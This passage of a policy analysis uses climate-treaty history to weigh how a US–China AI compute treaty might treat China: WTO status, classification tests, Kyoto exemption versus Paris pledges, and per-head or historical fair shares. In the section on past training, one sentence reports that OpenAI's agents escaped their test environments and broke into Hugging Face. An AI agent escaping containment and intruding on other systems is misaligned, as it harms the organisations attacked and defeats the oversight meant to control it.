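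Premier Li Qiang announced on 23 September 2025 that China would seek no new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. According to the position paper China circulated the next day, which Kanth (2025) quotes at length in *Trade*, China kept its status as a developing member, its rights under existing agreements, and any solutions already agreed with other members in current talks. Existing WTO agreements contain about 150 provisions for special and differential treatment, according to The Standard's *China will not seek new WTO special and differential treatment*. Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025) reports that China's envoy Li Yihong said the country would go on defending other developing countries' right to ask for special treatment.

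China gave up little with this concession. Negotiators told Kanth that it might mean little because few WTO talks were under way. China had also been declining special treatment for years. Under the agreement on customs procedures, it accepted 94 percent of the provisions without a delay, carried out four more ahead of schedule, and made none conditional on outside help. It had claimed no special treatment in the talks on services regulation or on patents for COVID-19 vaccines.

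In 2019, under pressure from the first Trump administration, South Korea had already said it would seek no special treatment in future negotiations but would keep its developing-country status. Brazil made a similar promise in return for American support for its bid to join the OECD.

At the WTO in October 2025, over 50 countries commented on China's decision and disagreed about what it meant. Kanth (2025), in *WTO*, reports that the United States called it "very confusing" and took it as proof that China's past use of special treatment had been unjustified. Japan described China as "almost a developed country". Brazil and Jamaica concluded instead that developing countries have a sovereign right to choose whether to use special treatment.

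In its paper, China limits the decision to the WTO and denies that it sets a precedent for China's status or treatment under "any other international organization or international treaty". China Daily (2025) repeated the limit. China has therefore ruled out in advance treating the decision as a sign that it will accept the same terms as the United States on AI.

The decision is better evidence of how China bargains. Van Schaik and colleagues conclude that in climate talks, as in trade, China may give up benefits of developing-country status but not the status itself. Drafters of a compute treaty could therefore let China sign as a developing country and negotiate each duty separately. China might also accept a formal way to waive easier terms. Before the WTO's ministerial meeting in March 2026, it said it was open to voluntary opt-outs, and Britain wanted these to be legally binding and recorded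 in a register.

The trade formula would also be much harsher on China in a new treaty. At the WTO, China could promise not to seek new privileges because it kept its existing ones. A compute treaty would have no existing privileges to keep, so the same promise would leave China with no special terms at all. Beijing might well refuse to make it.

### Sorting China for a compute treaty

The choice of test would largely decide China's place in a compute treaty.

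| Test | Where China falls | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | Lower group, just under the high-income line | A few more years of growth |
| Chips owned | Either group, depending on where the line is | Export controls and Chinese chip production |
| Model capability | Top group, with the United States | A much wider gap between American and Chinese models |

Income is the easiest of these to measure and has the least to do with AI. An income test would put China in the lower group for now, but would put Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are non-Annex I countries under the climate convention, in the upper one.

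If countries are grouped by the number of chips they have, China's group depends on the threshold. China has 1.12 million known frontier chips, between 5 and 6 percent of the world total, so a threshold of one million chips would put it in the upper group, while a threshold of 10 percent of the world total would put it in the lower one. Export controls limit China's chip count, which makes it more likely to fall in the lower group.

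Other measures of computing infrastructure can mislead. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, lists about 369 data centres in China, 4,438 in the United States, and roughly 500 each in Germany and Britain. A treaty that used this count would rank China below Germany, although the count does not show how large the buildings are or what chips they hold. The report also puts American private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion and China's at $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to 1, but these figures leave out state money, which matters a great deal in China.

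China belongs in the upper group if countries are classified by model capability. Cai and Guan write that model production remains concentrated in the United States and China. DeepSeek-R1 alone would put China in that group if the test were whether a country's developers had trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold of the strictest ban in the published proposals.

The Fudan report is also useful for sorting everyone else. Cai and Guan divide the Global South into four types, according to what countries can do in AI and what they want from its governance:

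- Development-first countries, such as most members of the African Union, use AI policy mainly to pursue development.
- Rule-balancing countries, such as the members of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, adapt outside rules on safety and compliance.
- Sovereignty-shaping countries, such as India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, want technological and regulatory autonomy.
- External-embedding countries, such as the Pacific and Caribbean island states, rely on regional and international bodies.

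Cai and Guan define the Global South as countries outside the core of the AI value chain and of rule-making. That definition hardly fits China, which produces so many of the leading models. China is not among the examples in the report's abstract, and Cai and Guan group it with the United States and the EU as three powers whose rules the Global South has to deal with. The two scholars do not speak for the Chinese government, but a Chinese university published their report. A negotiator could cite its way of sorting countries by AI capability, which separates China from the developing world.

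The half of the typology that measures capability would work better in a treaty than the half that measures what governments want. A government can rewrite its AI strategy in a few weeks to qualify for a better category, but it can't build a chip industry that quickly. A drafter would still have to decide how much weight to give each part of capability, which covers infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulation.

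Different duties in a compute treaty call for different tests of a country's status. Model capability is the natural test for a ban on large training runs, because the danger comes from the most capable systems. A limit on chip stocks should depend on how many chips a country has, and income matters most in deciding who gets aid. Under these tests, China would have the same training limit as the United States, might get easier terms on chips, and would probably not qualify for aid. It could still call itself a developing country. Almost a quarter of the world's countries already have mixed status, counting as developing under some environmental treaties and developed under others, according to research that van Schaik and colleagues cite.

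### Categories that outlive their facts

The risk is that a country keeps its classification after the facts that justified it have changed. In 1992 it was fair to place China in the non-Annex I group of developing countries. Thirty-four years later it is still there. Castro and colleagues describe the annexes as an interim device that became a lasting division because the countries that gained from the exemption had a strong incentive to defend it.

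The same mistake would do harm much sooner in a compute treaty. Suppose a treaty gave easier terms to countries with fewer than two million chips and reviewed which countries qualified every five years. If China started with 1.12 million chips and doubled its stock every year, it would pass the limit after about ten months. By the first review it would have about 36 million chips, 18 times the limit, and would have kept the easier terms for more than four years after it stopped qualifying.

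Graduation should therefore be automatic. The treaty could set a compute threshold, measure countries against it at short intervals, and give every easier term an end date unless the parties agree to renew it. A country should move to the upper group without having to consent, since that requirement protected the climate list from change, and without needing its group's consent, since that requirement kept Argentina out. The threshold would also need regular adjustment. The World Bank raises its income thresholds with inflation, but a compute threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve.

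Other governments besides China would resist these rules. At the WTO, the African Group rejects forced graduation, and the African, Caribbean and Pacific states accept voluntary opt-outs only if they set no precedent for others. A test based on chips should worry these governments less than one based on income, because few of them have nearly enough chips to reach the threshold. The drafter could also reassure them with a clause stating that China's classification does not affect theirs. China sought similar protection when it limited its 2025 decision to the WTO.

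## Choosing between exemption and self-set pledges: Kyoto to Paris

Once a treaty has a category for developing countries, its drafters have to decide how to treat them. The Kyoto Protocol exempted them from emissions targets, while the Paris Agreement let them write their own pledges. A compute treaty could copy either design, and the climate record shows fairly clearly how each would go wrong.

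### The exemption agreed in Berlin

Governments settled China's exemption more than two years before they met in Kyoto. In spring 1995 the parties to the UNFCCC held their first conference, in Berlin, to judge whether industrialised countries' existing commitments, a voluntary aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, were adequate. New Zealand wanted the next round of cuts to include the developing countries that emitted most, and Australia wanted action by all parties. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the First Conference of the Parties* reports that China refused, saying that it could not accept any new categories of countries, that new commitments were inappropriate for developing ones, and that most states were not ready to negotiate a protocol.

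Developing countries' exemption from new duties was one of the few things that held their negotiating bloc, the G77, together. Small island states wanted industrialised countries to cut carbon dioxide by 20 percent by 2005, while oil exporters wanted to wait for more science. When the bloc deadlocked, India gathered 72 members behind a separate draft. Neither the islands nor India proposed new duties for developing countries. On the last night of the talks, Angela Merkel, the German minister who presided, shuttled between a room of developing-country ministers and a room of OECD ministers until they agreed at six in the morning.

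The Berlin Mandate opened talks on targets for Annex I countries and ruled out "any new commitments" for other countries. China kept the general duties it already had under the convention. Germany had argued that other states would take on commitments "at an appropriate time", once industrialised countries had agreed to cut emissions, and several Western governments seem to have expected the exemption to last only for the first round. But the mandate set no date for a second round and no condition that would start one.

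### Kyoto and the Senate

In December 1997 the Kyoto negotiators gave 39 industrialised parties targets ranging from an 8 percent cut for most European countries to a 10 percent increase for Iceland. The United States accepted a cut of 7 percent from 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. *Global Climate Change Treaty* (Fletcher 1998), a briefing for Congress, estimated that this target was 20 to 30 percent below projected American emissions, although officials expected credit for forests and other carbon sinks to considerably reduce the cuts needed. China signed the protocol within months and had no target.

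The American Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against this arrangement in July. In the Byrd–Hagel resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997), senators named China first among the exempt countries and set two conditions for signing a climate agreement. The United States should not sign any agreement that limited Annex I emissions unless developing countries also took on "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce" theirs "within the same compliance period", or any that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, so President Clinton could tell from the vote that the Senate would reject a treaty that did not meet these conditions.

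The first condition is less strict than its reputation suggests. A commitment to "limit" emissions can allow them to grow, as Iceland's target did, so on paper the Senate would accept an easier target for China than for the United States, provided China's did not start later. Kyoto set no target for China at all.

At Kyoto the American delegation asked for "meaningful participation" by developing countries. The G77 replied that the Berlin Mandate, which the United States had joined in adopting, exempted them from new commitments. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in March 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change*.

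A Chinese target might not have saved the treaty, because the second condition would still have applied, and Bush objected to the economic cost as well as the exemption. But the exemption gave senators of both parties an easy reason to refuse. The objection also lasted. In *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, published before the 2009 climate summit, the conservative Heritage Foundation argued that any later agreement that failed the Senate's test should meet the same fate as Kyoto.

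### What the exemption did to emissions

China emitted about 3.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 1997, the year of the Kyoto conference, and about 9.8 billion in 2012, when the first set of targets expired. World emissions rose from about 24 billion tonnes to about 35 billion over the same years. China therefore accounted for more than half of the increase, and it had no obligation to limit its emissions.

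Without the exemption, China would probably have stayed out of the protocol and emitted about as much. It was not realistically going to accept a cap, given what its delegation had said in Berlin. China burned most of that extra coal to supply an industrial boom that took off after it joined the WTO in 2001. India had the same exemption, but its emissions roughly doubled while China's nearly tripled, so the exemption alone doesn't explain the size of China's increase.

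The American refusal to join Kyoto added less to emissions than the political attention it received might suggest. If the United States had met its target on carbon dioxide alone, it would have emitted roughly 0.6 billion tonnes less in 2012, about a tenth of China's increase. The countries that retained their targets met them as a group, aided considerably by the collapse of Soviet-era industry. World emissions would still have risen steeply if Kyoto had worked as intended.

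The exemption did leave other governments with no way to respond under the treaty when China became the largest emitter, which happened before the first target period began. During that period, neither of the two largest emitters had a binding target. Japan cited their absence when it refused a target for the second period. Russia also refused one, and Canada left the protocol.

### From Copenhagen to Paris

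Governments meant to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol in Copenhagen in December 2009. They fought over how to check each other's cuts and, more importantly for this choice, over targets for 2050. Developed countries proposed halving global emissions by then and cutting their own by 80 percent. China objected to both targets, even though the second applied only to developed countries.

A global target combined with a target for developed countries also sets a limit for developing countries. Suppose each group emits 50 units. If the global total is halved to 50 and developed countries cut their emissions by 80 percent to 10, developing countries are left with 40, a fifth less than they started with, although nobody has written a target for them. A compute treaty with a global total and an American share would set China's share in the same indirect way, and Chinese negotiators would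 notice immediately.

The Copenhagen Accord contained neither figure and had no legal force. Dialogue Earth's *Entering the mainstream* reports that China was surprised when foreign media blamed it for the failure, and that the blame profoundly affected its later diplomacy. One feature of the accord that survived was a pair of appendices in which governments listed targets and actions they had chosen themselves. China could already list a carbon-intensity pledge it had announced shortly before the summit. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies describes that pledge as China's first international promise to limit carbon dioxide.

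In Durban in 2011, governments in effect reversed the Berlin Mandate by agreeing to negotiate, by 2015, an outcome with legal force "applicable to all Parties", with no exempt group. In return, the EU had offered to keep Kyoto going for a second period. China still worried that a treaty for everyone might assign it an emissions target. Two years later, in Warsaw, governments largely removed that worry by agreeing that each country would prepare its own contribution.

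In November 2014, Presidents Obama and Xi showed what such contributions could look like by jointly announcing targets in Beijing that each country had set for itself. The United States would cut emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025, and China's emissions would peak around 2030. The two presidents also agreed to add "in light of different national circumstances" to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. The other governments adopted the same wording in Lima a month later, and the Paris Agreement later included it.

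The formula worked because each government could defend it at home. China kept CBDR, which acknowledged that other countries had industrialised first. The United States got a phrase under which a country's duties could grow as its circumstances changed, regardless of which list it had been on in 1992. China also had domestic reasons to act, but the diplomatic sequence is useful in itself. The two largest emitters first agreed on the form of the deal, and about 190 other governments then worked from it.

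### What is binding in the Paris Agreement

Three paragraphs of Article 4 contain most of the design.

| Paragraph | Content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Each party prepares, communicates and maintains successive pledges, and pursues domestic measures aimed at achieving them | Binding ("shall") |
| 4.3 | Each new pledge goes beyond the last and reflects the party's highest possible ambition | A firm expectation ("will"), with no agreed test for a breach |
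| 4.4 | Developed countries take the lead with absolute, economy-wide cuts; developing countries do more over time and move towards economy-wide targets | A recommendation ("should", "are encouraged") |

Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement requires a government to have a pledge and to try to meet it, but not to succeed. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, as opposed to an obligation of result. A country that submits no pledge has broken a binding rule, but one that submits a weak pledge on time, adopts some policies towards it and then misses it probably hasn't.

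Some differentiation remains in Article 4.4 of the Paris Agreement, but most of the difference between countries' commitments now comes from what each government chooses to promise. China can submit a pledge without anyone first deciding whether it is a developing country, which is a large part of why the talks succeeded.

The final draft of Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with absolute targets. Hours before adoption, the American delegation objected because a binding target might have needed Senate approval, and the secretariat read out the change to "should" as a technical correction. Obama was then able to join without a Senate vote. Negotiators had written the Paris Agreement partly to avoid such a vote, eighteen years after Byrd–Hagel.

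### Wide participation, weak pledges

Kyoto set targets for 39 parties. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, and China and the United States ratified it in a joint ceremony in September 2016. Joining was easy because governments had promised little. Each autumn, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the cuts countries have pledged with the cuts the agreement's temperature goals require. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) analyses the October 2026 figures, and Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints them.

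| Cut in world emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if governments carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to keep warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest overshoot still possible | 18% | 45% |

The pledges for 2035 would deliver at most a third of the emissions cut needed for the 1.5°C path. They would lead to 2.6°C of warming this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), while UNEP expects 2.8°C under existing policies. This small difference is perhaps the most damaging evidence against self-set pledges, because it means governments have mostly promised what they were going to do anyway.

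Even the binding part works imperfectly. New pledges were due in 2025, but by October 2026 only about two thirds of countries had submitted one. At the climate conference in Antalya that November, governments failed to agree on guidance about what features pledges should have and postponed it to the next session (Chatterjee and Kung, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, 2026). The conference's overall political agreement also collapsed when the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026).

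World emissions nevertheless grew more slowly after Paris, by 0.8 percent a year since 2016 compared with 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but it is hard to tell how much the pledges contributed. Solar and wind power have spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and many governments would have bought cheap solar panels without a treaty. A compute treaty could not count on similar help from technology, because the closest substitute for compute is a better algorithm, which makes a dangerous model easier to train.

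### The American exits

President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and it had left by November 2020. President Biden rejoined three months later. Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect on 27 January 2026, and the United States is also due to leave the UNFCCC in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the exit from Paris alone would cancel about 0.1°C of progress. China has remained a party throughout. Before the Antalya conference, Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, expected observers to judge the meeting mainly by who took over the leadership role the United States had left.

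The Senate approved the UNFCCC in 1992, and Trump is leaving it anyway. On this evidence, a Senate vote makes a treaty only slightly harder to quit, though it makes it much harder to join. This weakens the argument that Obama should have sent the Paris Agreement to the Senate so that the next president couldn't leave it so easily. Chinese negotiators have watched all of this, and they have good reason to ask whether the United States would still honor a compute cap after its next election.

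### An exemption from a compute cap

An exemption would fail faster for compute than it did for carbon. Climate damage depends on the sum of everyone's emissions, so a cut by half the world still helps. The danger that a training cap addresses comes mainly from the most capable model anyone builds, and a cap that exempts one country leaves that country free to build it. If Scher and colleagues' guess about how fast China would catch up is right, a cap that exempted China would delay the danger by about six months.

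China's small share of the world's chips would not prevent this. If each of its 1.12 million known frontier chips performed like an H100 running at 40 percent of peak, together they could complete 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in the loosest published ban, in about 26 days. Nobody could gather all those chips for a single run, but a tenth of them would finish in under nine months. A cap could therefore cover some 94 percent of the world's chips and still leave out enough to reach that limit.

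The Senate would probably reject such a treaty too. It has never voted on a compute cap, so the evidence is indirect, but in 1997 no senator voted to exempt China from a limit on emissions. The main fear then was losing jobs and trade. Exempting China from a compute cap would add the fear of giving it a military advantage. A president could try to bypass the Senate with an executive agreement, as Obama did, but a binding limit on American companies would probably still need an act of Congress.

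A higher threshold for China in the same period, say 10²⁵ FLOP against 10²⁴ for the United States, would technically meet the Byrd–Hagel test. But it would be very unlikely to satisfy many senators, because it would allow Chinese developers to train with ten times as much compute as their American rivals.

The exemption fails once anyone on exempt territory, including an American company renting computing power there, trains a model above the cap. Under the strictest ban, which sets the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, the exemption would already have failed with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier, political warning would come if a legislature in a capped country made its consent depend on the exempt country's duties, as the US Senate did months before the Kyoto conference.

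### A compute pledge that each country writes itself

China could easily join a Paris-style compute treaty. Its foreign ministry already asks for each country's right to choose its own path of AI development, and a pledge that China wrote itself would be fully consistent with that right. The United States could join without Senate approval if the content of the pledges was not binding. Michael Kratsios's objection to "global governance" would also be weaker against a pledge that the United States wrote itself.

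But such a pledge could easily have no effect. Suppose a country's largest training run so far took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that its largest run triples in size every year. If its government pledges to stay below 10²⁷ FLOP, the pledge restricts nothing for five years. Under the Paris timetable, the government would be writing its next pledge at about that point, and could choose a higher number without ever having broken the first pledge.

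Governments would have stronger reasons to make weak pledges on AI compute than they have in climate talks. A country that cuts emissions too much loses some money but gets cleaner air, whereas one that limits its AI developers too much may fall behind a military rival. Each side would therefore want to see the other's proposed limit before offering a serious one. Obama and Xi dealt with a milder form of this problem by negotiating privately for months and announcing their climate pledges together. The two governments could do the same in the new AI dialogue, but a joint announcement would need figures that both sides could compare, such as the largest permitted training run, measured in FLOP.

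Failure would be harder to notice under self-set pledges than under an exemption, because nobody would be breaking a promise. If every government keeps its pledge while the largest training runs keep growing as fast as before the treaty, the pledges only describe existing plans. Other governments could find this out within a year if each pledge came with a forecast of what the country would do without it.

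### Combining the two

Neither exemption nor self-set pledges would be good enough alone for the most important limit, the one on single training runs. Paris-style pledges would work better on top of a common minimum. Both countries would accept the same binding ceiling on single training runs, starting on the same date. Each government could then write its own pledge for limits where differences do less harm, such as the growth of its chip stock or the share of compute that goes to research. The treaty should fix the format of these pledges in advance, since the Paris parties still have not agreed on one, and governments should renew their pledges every year.

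A compute treaty also needs a rule for when it takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by 55 countries, including Annex I countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. This rule let the protocol enter into force in 2005 without the United States. China's ratification counted toward the 55 countries but not toward the emissions threshold. If a compute cap took effect with only China or only the United States, it would restrain that country while the other caught up or pulled ahead. The treaty should therefore name both countries and take effect only after both have joined. This would give each country a veto, which in practice both already have.

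## Measuring a fair share by population and past use

A limit on chip stocks would require governments to divide a total between countries, unlike a common ceiling on single training runs. They would need a measure of fairness to do this, and also to judge a pledge that China wrote for itself. In climate talks, China and its allies proposed three measures: equal emissions per head, cumulative emissions per head since a chosen year, and contribution to warming. All three favoured China around 2009, when its researchers were working on them, but they favour it much less now. For compute, the population measures would give China a very large share, but the argument from past use mostly fails.

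### Three formulas for sharing emissions

The simplest measure gives every person the same allowance. If the world may emit B tonnes in a year, country i receives

Aᵢ = B × Nᵢ / N

where Nᵢ is the country's population and N is the world's. Rich countries could not get down to that level overnight, so the Global Commons Institute proposed "contraction and convergence", in which every country starts from its actual emissions and moves to an equal share per head by an agreed date. Chinese researchers objected that rich countries would keep bigger allowances during the transition only because they already emitted more.

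Their alternative was to count the past. Ding Zhongli, a geologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led a group that wanted to give negotiators numbers for the Copenhagen summit. Ding, Duan and colleagues (2009), in *Control of atmospheric CO2 concentration by 2050*, add up a country's emissions per head year by year:

Cᵢ = Σ Eᵢ(t) / Nᵢ(t)

Here Eᵢ(t) is the country's emissions in year t, and the sum runs from the start year to the present. From 1900 to 2005 it came to 468 tonnes of carbon for the United States and 24 for China, a ratio of about 19 to 1.

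To turn this into allowances, the group worked out how much the world could emit from 2006 to 2050 while keeping carbon dioxide below 470 parts per million. They gave each country a share of that amount in proportion to its population. Then they added what the country would have emitted since 1900 at the world average per head, and subtracted what it had actually emitted. China's share of the future amount was 257 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and its low past emissions added another 146 billion, for a total of 403 billion. The American share of 59 billion became a deficit of 199 billion. On this count, the United States had used up its whole allowance for 1900–2050 by 1963.

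The same method explains some of the anger over the 2050 targets that rich countries took to Copenhagen. Ding and colleagues calculated that under these targets, the G8 countries would emit four times as much per person between 1990 and 2050 as the rest of the world. They called the plan a rare "unequal treaty", the Chinese term for agreements that foreign powers forced on China in the nineteenth century.

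The Brazilian government had proposed a different measure in May 1997, during the talks that led to Kyoto. It would share out cuts among industrialised countries according to how much warming each had caused:

Rᵢ = R × ΔTᵢ / ΔT

R is the total cut, ΔTᵢ is the warming from country i's emissions, and ΔT is the warming from the whole group. To estimate ΔTᵢ, Brazilian scientists first calculated how much of a country's emissions stayed in the atmosphere after natural removal, then added up the heat from that concentration over every year it lasted. Countries that industrialised early therefore have a bigger share of warming than of current emissions. In 1990 developing countries produced 25 percent of emissions but had caused only 12 percent of the warming, according to the Brazilian chapter of *Equitable access to sustainable development* (Winkler, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2011). The Kyoto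 negotiators did not adopt the formula. Unlike the Chinese measure, it does not divide by population.

Winkler and colleagues were experts from the BASIC negotiating bloc (Brazil, South Africa, India and China) who wrote in a personal capacity. The four countries never agreed on one formula. A *Tianjin Expert Meeting summary* (2010) records that China and India wanted to base shares on cumulative emissions per head, Brazil on contribution to warming, and South Africa on a mix of responsibility, capability and sustainable development. South Africa had good reason to differ, since the Chinese method left it 7 billion tonnes for 2000–2049 and its own method left it 29 billion. China's allowance differed little between the two methods, at 427 billion tonnes under its own and 399 billion under South Africa's.

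### Start year, population and trade

The start year affects industrialised countries far more than China. In the Chinese chapter of the BASIC study, moving it from 1900 to 1970 lowers China's allowance from 427 to 363 billion tonnes. The same change turns the industrialised countries' deficit of 239 billion tonnes into a surplus of 9 billion.

Rich countries have usually argued for counting emissions from 1990, when the UN's climate panel published its first assessment, on the grounds that nobody should be liable for harm they did not know they were causing. The Chinese team replied that older emissions are still warming the planet, whatever people knew at the time. That is a good argument about who caused the warming, but a weaker one about who deserves blame.

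Another argument for a later date is that early industrialisers burned a lot of coal while inventing machines that later ones could buy. Ding and colleagues concede that this gives rich countries some reason to ask for a start after 1900. The Chinese team in the BASIC study tried to allow for the difference in technology by discounting older emissions by 1.5 percent a year, which cut the rich countries' historical responsibility by about a quarter.

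Population raises a similar problem. If allowances grow with population, governments gain from having more people, so the Chinese researchers used population from a single year. The BASIC study chose 2000, when China had about 21 percent of the world's people. It now has about 17 percent. Using today's share would reduce China's allowance from a 1900 start from 427 to about 335 billion tonnes, a larger cut than moving the start year to 1970 would cause.

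National averages also hide differences between rich and poor people in the same country. The low emissions of a village in Gansu, for example, can mask those of a wealthy household in Shanghai. Climate Action Network's *Basic Climate Equity* praises the BASIC study but criticises it for giving these differences almost no attention.

China's best remaining objection to the usual figures is that Europe has outsourced some of its emissions by buying goods made in China, as Van Schaik and colleagues note. The Chinese team agreed in principle that importers should be held responsible for such past emissions, but thought them almost impossible to measure. Recent estimates that assign emissions to the final consumer lower China's annual total by roughly a tenth and raise Europe's. This narrows the gap between them but does not restore the 2005 gap.

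### How China's own emissions weakened its case

World emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will be about 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The table combines that total with national figures from GlobeChart's *Global CO₂ Emissions* and *CO₂ Emissions by Country*. GlobeChart is an anonymous data site, so its figures are suitable only for rough comparisons.

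| | Share of world population | Tonnes of CO₂ per head, 2026 | Share of emissions since 1850 | Cumulative emissions per head (world average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 15.0 | 25% | 6.1 |
| EU | 5% | 5.1 | 17% | 3.1 |
| China | 17% | 9.0 | 14% | 0.8 |
| India | 17% | 2.2 | 3% | 0.2 |

(The last column divides each country's share of past emissions by its share of today's population.)

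An EU database that counts all greenhouse gases puts the three largest emitters in the same order. The 2025 shares in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) work out to about 18 tonnes per person in the United States, 11 in China and 3 in India.

A rule that gave everyone the same emissions allowance would no longer help China and would now require it to cut, because its people emit about twice the world average. They emit about as much as people in Britain did in 2005. Chinese negotiators can still point out that Americans emit more per head.

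The cumulative measure still favours China, though less each year. Total past emissions per current resident were nearly 15 times as high in the United States as in China in 2005, and are about 7 times as high now. Over the same period, China's figure rose from 43 percent of the world average to about 80 percent. At present rates it will pass the average within about ten years, and China would then be in deficit under its own researchers' formula.

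China is also using up the allowance that Ding's group calculated for it. It has emitted roughly 210 billion tonnes since the start of 2006, a little over half of the 403 billion, and 24 of the 45 years remain. At the current rate, the rest will last until the early 2040s. The group had projected that China would exceed the allowance by about 63 billion tonnes if its emissions per head peaked in 2035 at Japan's 2005 level.

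Ignoring past emissions altogether would be worse for China. The Global Carbon Project estimated that from January 2026 the world could emit another 1,055 billion tonnes and stay within 2°C. An equal split gives each person about 127 tonnes. At present rates, that would last the average American between eight and nine years, the average Chinese person 14, the average European 25 and the average Indian 58. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) puts the remaining amount for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes. China's equal share of that would last about two years.

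The Brazilian formula now also works against China. By one estimate, China has caused more warming than the EU, although counts that leave out land clearing still put the EU slightly higher. If governments extended the formula to every country, China would have to cut emissions by about as much as the whole EU. India now has the strong case that China had in the 1990s, and it can make the same arguments against China.

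### Dividing compute by population

China's per-head case on compute is as strong as its climate case used to be. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about 9 to 1. The United States has about 340 million people and China 1.4 billion, so the advantage per head is about 37 to 1.

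Epoch AI's count of frontier chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, gives a rough check on the ratio. Of 20.2 million chips, 1.12 million have known Chinese owners and 3.36 million have small or unknown owners. Assuming Americans own all the rest, the ratio of American to Chinese chips is 14 to 1 if none of those 3.36 million are Chinese-owned, and 3.5 to 1 if they all are. Parrack's figure falls inside that range, but the range is wide and a chip count ignores how powerful the chips are. A treaty would need a proper inventory before using such a ratio to set limits.

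An equal split per head does not depend on the ratio. If the two countries pooled their compute and divided it by population, China would get about 80 percent, up from 10 percent now by Parrack's figure. The American share would drop from 90 percent to 20, and no American government would sign that. If the United States kept everything it has, China would need 37 times its present compute to match it per head.

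A worldwide split would give China less, about 17 percent of the chips, or 3.4 million on Epoch's count. India would get slightly more. The United States would get about 0.8 million, fewer than China is already known to own. China would therefore gain most from a per-head rule if it negotiated with the United States alone, because at the UN, where it prefers to discuss AI, it would have to share the gain with India and Africa.

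Compute is easier to count than carbon. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as detectable and quantifiable, and list redistributing it between countries as one option for governments. But trade complicates the count, as it does for carbon. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, and an American data centre can serve users in Brazil, so negotiators would have to choose whether to count compute by owner, location or user. Counting by user would probably lower the American total considerably, because American AI companies have customers all over the world.

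Population may be the wrong basis for dividing up training compute. It is a reasonable basis for energy, because everyone needs to heat a home and cook, so a country with four times as many people has a good claim to more. The same is true of the compute used to answer users' questions, because more users need more chips. But a developer can train a model once and then copy it for any number of people, so having four times as many people as the United States does not mean China needs a training run four times as large.

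The per-head argument therefore applies to only part of a country's compute. In Larsen and Dean's example of an unrestricted AI company, 19 percent of compute goes to serving customers and 64 percent to research on more capable models. Population is some help in deciding how to share the compute that serves customers, but very little help with the research compute.

### Whether past training creates a debt

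CBDR rests partly on past contribution, so a Chinese negotiator could try to argue that American companies should use less compute now because they have used far more in the past. The argument has a physical basis for carbon, because about a fifth of the carbon dioxide from a power station stays in the air for more than 800 years, and every tonne that one country emits leaves less room for others.

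A past training run does not reduce the amount of compute other countries can use later. It leaves behind a model, some knowledge of how to build the next one, and perhaps a commercial or military lead. That lead may be unfair, but other countries can catch up, whereas they can't undo a century of emissions.

Some AI systems have done harm. Parrack describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and reports that OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. But victims can take such harm up with the company responsible, and the harm does not give a country a debt to others that grows with every FLOP it uses.

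Past research may have used up some of the world's safety margin, which is the closest thing compute has to a carbon budget. Because algorithms keep improving, a cap agreed today has to be lower than one agreed in 2020. China could argue that American laboratories did most of the research that made the cap so tight, and that latecomers are now restricted because of it. This argument has some merit, but Chinese developers have also published methods that make training cheaper, and they have learned a great deal from American research. Ding's group conceded that late industrialisers gained from older technology in a similar way, and the point applies with more force to compute because a published algorithm can be copied at almost no cost.

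Even if negotiators accepted a historical measure, it would mostly reflect recent use. If a country's training compute triples every year, the latest year accounts for two thirds of its cumulative use, and the latest two years for almost nine tenths. The start year, which climate negotiators fought over for decades, would hardly matter. A country that expanded quickly could go from below its fair share to above it in a year or two, whereas China's cumulative emissions took decades to approach the world average.

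However, ignorance of the harm, a standard defence against historical claims, is weaker for AI. A few scientists had worked out by 1900 that burning coal would warm the Earth, but they expected the change to be slow and mostly welcome. The heads of leading AI companies have warned about the dangers of their technology while building it, so a developer could hardly plead ignorance if a past training run did cause lasting damage.

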